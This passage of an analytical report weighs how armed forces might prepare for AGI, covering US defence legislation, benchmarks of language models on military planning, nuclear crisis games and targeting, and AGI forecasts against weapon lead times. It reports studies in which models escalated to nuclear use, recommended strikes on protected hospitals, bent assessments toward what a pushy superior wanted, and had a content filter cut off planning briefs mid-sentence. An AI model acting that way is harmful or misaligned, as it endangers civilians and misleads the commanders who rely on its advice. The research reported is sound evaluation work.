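Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for the committee. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported in *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the defence acts, that no public material as of 30 June showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether the committee had met. No later announcement has been found.

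This is weak evidence that the committee does not exist, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it. Outsiders also have fewer ways to check than before. Vincent found that the redesigned website of the Super Intelligence Office, whose chief sits on the committee, names only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme or describe the rest of the office. The report due in January should provide the first solid evidence of what the committee has done.

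### The Harrigan amendment

Representative Pat Harrigan's proposal for the fiscal 2027 act was much more specific. The version he submitted to the House in June 2026 would have the Pentagon's AI chief run an AGI Preparedness Initiative. The chief's office would define tiers of AGI by what systems can do in areas such as cyberattack, deception and military research, and use the tiers to guide intelligence collection and purchases.

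The office would then run war games to find out how advanced AI could cause a crisis or disrupt existing operational plans, which is close to Dewar's search for vulnerable assumptions. It would write response plans for those scenarios, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in an emergency. It would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers. A dedicated team would track China's progress and produce a classified assessment at least once a year. Within a year of enactment, the office would have to produce a plan for using its findings in contingency plans, campaign plans and the allocation of forces.

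Harrigan also wanted a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a "centralized, highly secure" project. The study would cover the project's size, location, staff, chain of command and protection against spies. The U.S.-China commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, whereas Harrigan's study would have officials work out what such a project required without starting it. Rivals might mistake the study for the start of a project, which could give them a reason to hurry.

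The amendment covers most of what Dewar's method calls for. It includes shaping actions, such as protecting model weights and reviewing export controls, and a research programme on countermeasures that could serve as a hedge. But it doesn't tie any decision to a tier, so the Pentagon could determine that China had reached a higher tier without changing anything in response.

Its fate is unclear. The House rejected the first rule for debating the defence bill on 30 June and approved a second by 214 votes to 211 on 21 July, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a Harrigan amendment on the AI chief's duties among 54 that the House adopted together by voice vote. The package also covered LED lighting on ships and helmets for babies with flattened skulls, so the amendment's adoption is weak evidence of support for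 planning on AGI. The list's one-sentence summary of the amendment mentions tracking China's AI and countering hostile AI, but not AGI, and Harrigan may have narrowed the text since June. The House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America’s Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the whole bill's passage on 23 July.

Senators had similar proposals to consider. In March, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list from With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, included proposals to add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the annual report on China's military and to make AGI threats part of the AI chief's duties. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, were still comparing the bill the House had passed with one from a Senate committee.

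A later text, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and appears to be the compromise between the chambers. It has no AGI preparedness section in the title on research and development, where Harrigan wanted it. The proposal may still be elsewhere in the text, because negotiators can move provisions, as they did the year before, when Section 235 of the House bill helped to form Section 1535 in a different title of the act.

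### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain, Australia and NATO do not appear to have a body to prepare armed forces for AGI. No public law or defence strategy in Britain or Australia sets one up, and NATO has not announced one. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangers to national security, but it belongs to the science ministry and does not plan military forces.

Officials may have considered the question despite this silence, since much of this work would be secret. But the silence leaves allies dependent on assumptions made in Washington. If an American company builds AGI, an ally will need to know whether it can use the system in a war, whose computers the system will run on, and what happens if the United States withdraws access. An ally could ask for these terms now, which would take little effort and offer some protection if AGI is built.

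### Preparation that moves no money

Sceptics who want to leave AGI out of military plans can object that contingency planning would produce committee meetings and a report without changing any unit, contract or budget. It would also leave the senior people involved less time for the AI that already works.

Basumallik and colleagues support the committee but take seriously the danger that it could become a "box-checking exercise". Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Even if it began on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and may send subordinates, who could write an acceptable report and put off the hard disagreements. The committee also has to compete with Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which declares that "speed wins".

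Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Harrigan seems to have expected staffing problems like this. His amendment would have required annual reports on how many posts the Pentagon had authorised and filled for AGI preparedness, and measurable benchmarks for the work.

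Supporters can answer that Pentagon committees have sometimes produced action, as Basumallik and colleagues say they did on software modernisation and autonomous systems. The comptroller's seat on the committee and the requirement for goals that can inform budgets make action more likely. The committee also has eleven months between its report and its expiry to put its findings into practice, if Congress keeps asking. But the sceptics are right that a hedge has to change something that would matter in a crisis, such as a contract clause, a trained team or a network's wiring, and a report can only recommend such changes.

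### Hedges built for slow change

People who expect AGI soon object that signposts work only if change is gradual. The ministry with 50 trained software specialists needed 15 months to expand its team and had 18 months' warning. If AI that improves AI cuts the warning to three months, the ministry will be a year late, after believing for several years that it was prepared.

Fixed schedules make this worse. If progress sped up tenfold, as Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine, a committee that meets every three months would face what used to be thirty months' worth of progress between meetings. The law's deadlines are slow even for ordinary progress. Section 1533 of the 2026 act gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major systems in use. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier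 models many times a year.

A contingency planner can respond by relying less on warning. An isolated command network and officers who have practised working without computers protect the launchers on the first day of an attack, even if no one saw it coming. Signposts remain useful against new missiles or undersea sensors, because a rival still has to build them in factories that are hard to hide. A ministry that fears sudden change should therefore secure its networks first and focus most of its monitoring on hardware of this kind.

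## How well current general-purpose models handle military situations

Supporters of the three positions disagree first about how capable AI already is. For decades, people argued about this mainly from philosophy and from games such as chess. Armed forces and researchers have since tested AI on planning, crisis decisions and targeting, so part of the dispute is now about test results.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

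In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to compare the speed and accuracy of AI tools with those of military staff. Much of the work was drawing up courses of action, which are alternative plans for reaching an objective, such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

The Air Force said that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not work. The mistakes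 were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, even though cloud can hide the heat they home in on.

An officer who knows the missile would see the problem, though a tired one with ten plans to read might not. Critics could fairly call this a lack of context. The general said developers had only two weeks to write their tools, too little time to include every relevant factor. If he is right, some of the software used only the factors its programmers had thought of, a limitation Hubert Dreyfus criticized in the programs of 1965. People also made mistakes, and Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* found the software about as accurate as they were. It also reported that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have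 raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

The tool's speed advantage shrinks if someone has to check the plans. Suppose 70 percent of its plans are valid and an officer needs four minutes to check each one. She would have to check 4.3 plans on average (3 ÷ 0.7) to find three valid ones, which would take about 17 minutes. The human staff took about that long to write three plans, and someone would have to check those too. The tool would still be faster, but by a factor of about two rather than 400.

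In the third experiment, in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools to American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

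Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The people and the AI tools both received about 20 pages of briefing, which the people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. None of the tools was ready for real use, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that a unit can execute.

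The comparison is also between the best machine performance and ordinary human performance. Staff announced weather changes by hand instead of building weather into the simulation, so the 97 percent does not show that anyone had fixed the problem with clouds.

Even so, the result is some evidence against Mary Cummings's view that people keep their advantage as uncertainty grows, because the problems were unfamiliar to everyone and the people did worse than the software. But the briefing contained the relevant facts, and the difficulty was absorbing them quickly. DASH did not test whether software would notice an important fact that the briefing left out.

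### Working out what the problem is

Before a headquarters drafts plans, its staff works out what the problem is, a step called mission analysis. Officers read the orders, intelligence reports and legal advice, and tell the commander what the mission requires, what remains uncertain and which decisions are coming. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on this work. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI tools to the US military.

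Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. They also listed what a competent brief should contain and which mistakes it should avoid, 1,257 items in all. For each crisis, each model wrote several briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model marked them against the list. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right.

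The items a brief should contain fall into three groups. The table gives the pass rate for each group, with examples from the earlier case of a commander deciding whether to blow up a bridge.

| What the brief had to do | Illustration | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Report something that one document states | The bridge can carry 50 tonnes | 58% |
| Combine facts from several documents | Enemy tanks weigh 60 tonnes, so they cannot safely cross | 49% |
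| Infer something that no document states | Stranding civilians would undermine the reason for being there | 33% |

In one crisis, the United States protects Cuban civilians from their own government. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and separately called for the release of evidence of the killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would itself weaken the regime, which was the point of the commander's approach. About six in ten failures were omissions of this kind. Models were good at passing on constraints (72 percent) and poor at identifying what information the commander would need next (31 percent).

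The models also made errors that could do harm. Their briefs contained an average of three to five mistakes from the experts' list, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, in which a critical item earns 9 points and a critical mistake loses 9. A brief that collected 65 of 100 available points and made one critical mistake would score 0.56. The sixteen models in the main comparison scored between 0.30 and 0.57.

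The models did worst where the documents left the most unsaid, but people may too, so these results may be weaker evidence for the critics than they seem. The study has no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. It is also not obvious what a good staff would score. When four trained planners marked the same 190 items, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a human brief might lose many points because its writers had a different view of what mattered. The word limit also lowered the models' scores, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.078 higher without it.

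Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief the model wrote for one crisis and four out of five for another, mid-sentence and without explanation. A headquarters that had replaced its planners with a commercial model could be left without a complete brief.

### Advice in a crisis

Research on how language models behave in crises expanded with two studies in 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations and found that most escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China war game to models and national security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), those models also could not meaningfully account for differences between opponents, which is a clear failure to grasp context.

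*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios with real countries filled in. Jensen and Reynolds work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which partnered with Scale AI on the study. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they had to choose between force and no force, those first three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and less often to China and Russia.

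All seven models are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), published by the same institutions, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers in all. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

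Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common, and the combined share of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. The models chose these options most often when advising North Korea (31 percent on average) and least often when advising the United States (10 percent). In the earlier benchmark, models recommended force more readily to the United States than to its rivals. The two tests used different questions, so this may not be a real reversal, but a planner should not assume that one model's tendencies will carry over to the next.

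Some of the variation by country may reflect good judgment, since Pakistan's real doctrine threatens early nuclear use and North Korea's position differs greatly from America's. The variation between identical runs is harder to defend. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time would give it in all five runs only about 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵), so the low figure is compatible with fairly consistent answers. But on 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would not know that the next answer might be completely different. Nobody gave the questions to human experts, who might also disagree with each other or change their minds.

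Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other and against copies of themselves, instead of asking them isolated questions. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. Occasionally, to represent an accident, the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model about the change.

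The models reasoned about their particular opponents, unlike Lamparth's. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 correctly identified its rival's announcements as unreliable, but wrongly attributed this to poor self-control rather than strategy. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four games without a deadline, but escalated sharply and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance only about 3 percent of the time. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change.

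The other models badly misinterpreted this change. In one game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" could be hiding a real strike, but Gemini still predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 instead chose an extreme nuclear option, which the accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Human leaders have often failed in the same way, recognizing a crucial fact but not acting on it.

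Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, far above the rate of under 2 percent in the CSIS study. Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. The games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. Even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each choice would produce it in 47 percent of games (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the difference may come from the models and from the design of the games, which had winners and losers and gave the leaders aggressive personalities. No model made even a minimal concession, although the rules allowed it.

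Payne had no human players for comparison, and the models were surely trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy. He based the game's options on an escalation ladder by the nuclear theorist Herman Kahn, so a model's output about firebreaks and credibility may repeat what strategists wrote about similar situations. The advice could still be useful, since officers learn from the same books, but the games are weak evidence of how models would handle crises unlike those in the books.

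### Targeting and the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The models recommended what to attack and with what forces. Their tactical score was based on choice of targets, allocation of resources, timing, and preservation of their own force. The study also measured how often the recommendations respected the law of war.

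Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 in open country and deserts but 0.80 in cities. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell further, from 0.85 to 0.64. All nine models also did worse in insurgencies than in wars between states, and when one side was much stronger than the other. Li and colleagues attribute this to having to consider civilians, protected buildings and fighters without uniforms, which makes it a problem of context. But officers also find cities difficult, and Li and colleagues scored the models against checklists, not against officers.

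Claude complied with the law of war in 92 percent of cases, but an 8 percent violation rate is far too high for software that recommends strikes. Models that identified the legal constraints in a situation also tended to comply with them, so most violations seem to occur when a model fails to identify a constraint. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 percent.

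Models small enough to run on a laptop did much worse, complying between 31 and 39 percent of the time. Some recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Compressing one of these models to save memory reduced its compliance from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. A unit cut off from its data centre might have only a model like this, so a ministry cannot assume that its soldiers at the front will have models that perform as well as the largest ones.

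*WARBENCH* has two weaknesses as evidence. Three of the nine models also served as judges, so they graded their own answers as well as the other models'. The scenarios also come from documented wars, and a model that recognises a disguised battle may draw on its actual outcome. Li and colleagues discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised, but their stricter check required access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could not run it on the commercial models.

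### Proofs, plans and enemies

The best model in *MA-Bench* missed more than a third of the items on a staff checklist, even though AI systems in 2026 proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Claude Opus 5, for example, missed that a brief should name seven partner governments. Noticing this is surely easier than proving a conjecture. The main difference seems to be how models can learn each task.

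A developer can have a model attempt a proof thousands of times, check every attempt with a program that never accepts a wrong proof, and adjust the model to make the successful steps more likely. No such program exists for judging what an enemy intends. Four experienced planners cannot even reliably agree on whether a brief contains a given point, so a model trained on their marks would learn partly from noise. This difference is a plausible cause of the "growing chasm" that Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues described.

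War provides little other feedback. A country may fight one major war in thirty years, and nobody can replay it with a different plan to see what would have happened. The measures that armies do collect can mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) warns against relying on numbers, citing the body count that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to judge progress in Vietnam, a war it was losing. A model trained to maximise such a number could become very good at raising it without helping to win the war.

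Enemies also plant false evidence, a problem that doesn't arise with a mathematical conjecture, and some general research suggests that models are vulnerable to it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that a single piece of deceptive evidence can substantially raise a model's belief in a false claim. Ordinary fact-checking did little to counter this because the evidence resembled sound but uncertain reasoning. The study's proposed defence is to have another model guess why someone would produce the evidence, as intelligence officers do with a source, and then attach a warning.

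Pressure from one's own side can also distort an assessment. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on data analysis. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed when someone pushed for a particular answer. If this holds in a headquarters, a colonel already convinced that the enemy will attack may get a well-argued assessment that agrees with him. A ministry that chose its model by accuracy alone could make the problem worse. Neither study used military material, and human analysts also tell commanders what they want to hear.

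Enemies also adapt, and none of the tests above included a human opponent who had studied the model and was trying to beat it. An Air Force evaluator who calls a plan viable has judged that it follows doctrine and is physically possible, but the plan has not yet been tested against an opponent trying to make it fail.

Developers may narrow the gap. They can use experts' checklists to score models' answers during training. The *MA-Bench* checklists are public, which will help with this but will also make later scores on the test harder to trust. Models could also practise against each other in simulated wars, much as programs did to master Go. Go's rules cover the whole game, but a simulation's rules don't cover everything that can happen in a real war, so models would meet only the surprises that the designers or players can produce within those rules.

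### Older systems fail too

Much simpler machines also fail when conditions change. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Congressional auditors traced the failure to the battery's clock, which counted time in tenths of a second and lost about 0.000000095 seconds to rounding at each count. The error was harmless if crews ran the system for only a few hours before moving, as its designers expected. This battery had run for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, and its timing was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place.

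In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles, apparently because sunlight had reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had context that the warning system lacked. He judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. It is difficult to test whether a current model would have done the same, because its training data contains many accounts of that night.

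Neither system used machine learning. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, expects AI to make more frequent and more serious errors when armed forces move it from civilian uses into war, and argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict them. Enough missiles at once would overwhelm even Israel's Iron Dome, which reportedly stops 90 percent of the missiles fired at the areas it protects.

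A ministry that buys only narrow systems will still face brittleness, but it can check their answers more easily. Major General Luke Cropsey argued for restricting AI to limited uses at first, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, because officers then have a fairly good idea of what the right result should look like. They can't check a general-purpose model this way when it explains a situation that none of them has met before.

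### How much of the argument about context survives

Some failures that look like missing context come from a lack of tools. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, from the US Army War College, reports that Donovan, a planning tool, guessed troops' movement times instead of calculating them and could not reason about geography. Engineers can fix mistakes like these by connecting a model to a calculator and a mapping program.

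Recent tests have most weakened the claim that current methods cannot produce contextual understanding. If Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen were strictly right that machine learning cannot replace abductive reasoning, models should have failed almost every *MA-Bench* item that required an inference. The models passed a third of these items, which were set in fictional crises that had never appeared on the public internet. Payne's models also produced explanations for their rivals' behaviour, many of them correct.

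A weaker version of that claim could still be true, because current methods may stop improving well below the level of a good staff. The evidence is mixed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared stronger and weaker models from the same developer. The stronger model did better in three of four cases, but giving models more time to reason made no consistent difference. A planner would learn much more from the same test on next year's models, with some human-written briefs for comparison.

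The claim that current systems fail in unfamiliar conditions has held up well, especially in situations that involve cities, deception or deadlines. People would not necessarily do better, as the operators in the third DASH experiment found. The philosophical claim that no machine can understand anything has not been refuted either, but only because no test score could count as evidence against it.

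Nobody has yet reported the experiment that would be most useful for deciding on staffing. A ministry could give one headquarters its usual staff and another a much smaller staff with the best available model, then test both against an experienced opposing force that knows which model it faces and has had a month to practise fooling it.

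## When AGI might arrive, compared with how long weapons take to field

People who want ministries to plan on AGI and people who want to leave it out disagree about when it will arrive as well as about what today's models can do. How much the date matters depends on what a ministry is buying. A warship ordered next year may still be at sea in the 2060s, so the mistakes models make in 2026 are a poor guide to the AI that will exist during its lifetime. If AGI arrived in 2040, the ship would be near the start of its service, but small drones would already have gone through eight generations.

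### Forecasts in late 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, discusses a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers that produced some of the latest dates for AGI's arrival. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts. About 1,900 people have entered estimates for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), a question on a public forecasting site. The most recent forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by members of the group behind *AI 2027*.

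| Forecast | Made | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that beat people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms very good professionals in every desk job | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |
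| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | One system that passes several tests, including a two-hour conversation with sceptical judges | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from definitions. In one survey, the same researchers gave dates 69 years apart for machines that beat people at every task and machines that could take over every occupation. The wording seems to have changed their answers, since a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines, but the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*. They also report that framing a single definition differently can move estimates by ten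 to fifteen years.

A military could face something like AGI before the panel's date, because the panel's definition excludes some systems that could matter for defence. To count, an AI must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful desk tasks in each occupation. More than half the panel must also agree that it exists. A secret system that cost ten times as much as an analyst would not count, though an intelligence agency might be willing to pay for one.

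Metaculus's definition of AGI requires some robotic skill, which the working definition does not, but a system could get through two hours of hard questions without being able to run a headquarters for a month. Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

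### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published *AI 2027* (2025), though their median dates were later. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point.

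The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their estimates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The November revision was much larger. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of this by November had been less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term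 means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

The evidence for this revision is fairly thin. METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If it were 1.3 times, AI would have contributed a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors in their modelling, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed. Their simpler methods support the revision, giving dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps them.

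The experts in Croxton's November article for Defense One point to the same acceleration. They say superintelligent AI could arrive "as soon as" 2027, which is an early possibility, not the most likely year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to METR's estimate, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when progress takes longer.

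Forecasters tend to revise their AGI dates in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked named forecasters who define AGI in roughly the same way, as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, several of them moved their dates later and only one moved earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. They were all reacting to the same news, so a planner should not treat their agreement as independent evidence.

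Over a longer period, forecasts for AGI have clearly moved earlier. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) cites surveyed researchers whose median date for automating work like AI research was 2060. According to Sarma and colleagues, the estimated wait for AGI on Metaculus has fallen from about fifty years to about five. Most of that change happened before 2025. The site's median moved from April 2030 in an early 2025 forecast to November 2030 in mid-2026, although the gap between the quartiles narrowed from more than eleven years to less than nine.

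### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, but many forecasts of smaller steps can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months.

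Some forecasts were far too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

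This is a good reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, though it does not show by how much. Both cases concern mathematics and programming, and AI may progress more slowly in military judgment. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, which fits the sceptics' view that adoption is slow.

The *AI 2027* scenario has been more accurate than most forecasts, but it predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75 percent. A planner who had assumed that developments would take about a third longer than the scenario predicted would have been quite accurate.

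### Lead times and service lives

A weapon's lead time runs from the decision to acquire it to its first use by a unit. The US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average from formal start to first usable capability. The lead time is often longer, because officials can spend years studying a requirement before the programme formally starts.

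Ships and aircraft then serve for decades. The US Navy designed its Arleigh Burke destroyers to last 35 years and its nuclear aircraft carriers to last about 50. Boeing delivered the last B-52 bomber in 1962, and the Air Force plans to fly the type into the 2050s. Engineers replace the engines, radars and software during that time, so a refit can add AI that nobody imagined when the ship or aircraft was ordered. But enlarging a ship's hull or generators in a refit is expensive, and a refit can't use the space saved by a smaller crew as well as a new design could.

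Small drones change far more quickly. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their drones' radios and software within weeks to get past new jamming. In 2023 the Pentagon launched its Replicator programme to field thousands of drones and other autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but it reportedly delivered hundreds. Eighteen months is an ambitious cycle for a large military in peacetime, even for cheap equipment.

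### A ship and a drone

Suppose a navy orders a ship and a batch of drones in January 2027. It receives the ship at the start of 2037 and retires it at the start of 2067, but it replaces the drones eighteen months after ordering them. Metaculus provides a forecast distribution that puts AGI's arrival early, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts provide one that puts it late.

The experts' dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80 percent likely. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. If the first 20 percentage points are spread evenly over the twelve years from 2027, the chance of AGI before the ship's delivery is about 17 percent (20 × 10/12). The chance by its retirement is about 61 percent.

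The early distribution gives AGI a 75 percent chance of arriving by October 2036, three months before the ship is delivered. Metaculus gives no figure for 2067, so any estimate for that year needs an assumption about how the forecast continues. The chance that AGI has not arrived falls from 50 to 25 percent in about six years. If it keeps halving every six years, AGI has a 99 percent chance of arriving before the ship retires, or 93 percent if each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

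| Chance that AGI arrives before | Early distribution | Late distribution |
|---|---|---|
| The drones are replaced (mid-2028) | 28% | 3% |
| The ship is delivered (2037) | 75% | 17% |
| The ship is retired (2067) | 93–99% | 61% |

The two distributions give very different probabilities that AGI will arrive by the time the ship is delivered, but both put the probability that it will arrive before the ship retires above 50%. To justify leaving AGI out of the design because it is too far away, a planner would need a much later forecast than the panel's, such as the researchers' forecast of 2116.

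The planner could instead argue that navies will be slow to use AGI. If a rival navy needs ten years to use it effectively, AGI can matter to the ship only if it arrives before 2057, which has about a 49 percent chance under the late distribution. If adoption takes twenty years, the chance falls to about 35 percent. Slow adoption weakens the case for designing the ship around AGI, but it does not make the possibility negligible.

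For the drones, by contrast, the assumption about when AGI will arrive matters little, because the navy can choose again in mid-2028, when it will know more, and a wrong guess affects only one batch. AGI still has a 28 percent chance of coming before the drones under the early distribution, and Lifland and colleagues would put the chance higher. Over the forty years from the ship's order to its retirement, the navy chooses a hull once and drones about 26 times.

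### Decisions that are hard to repeat

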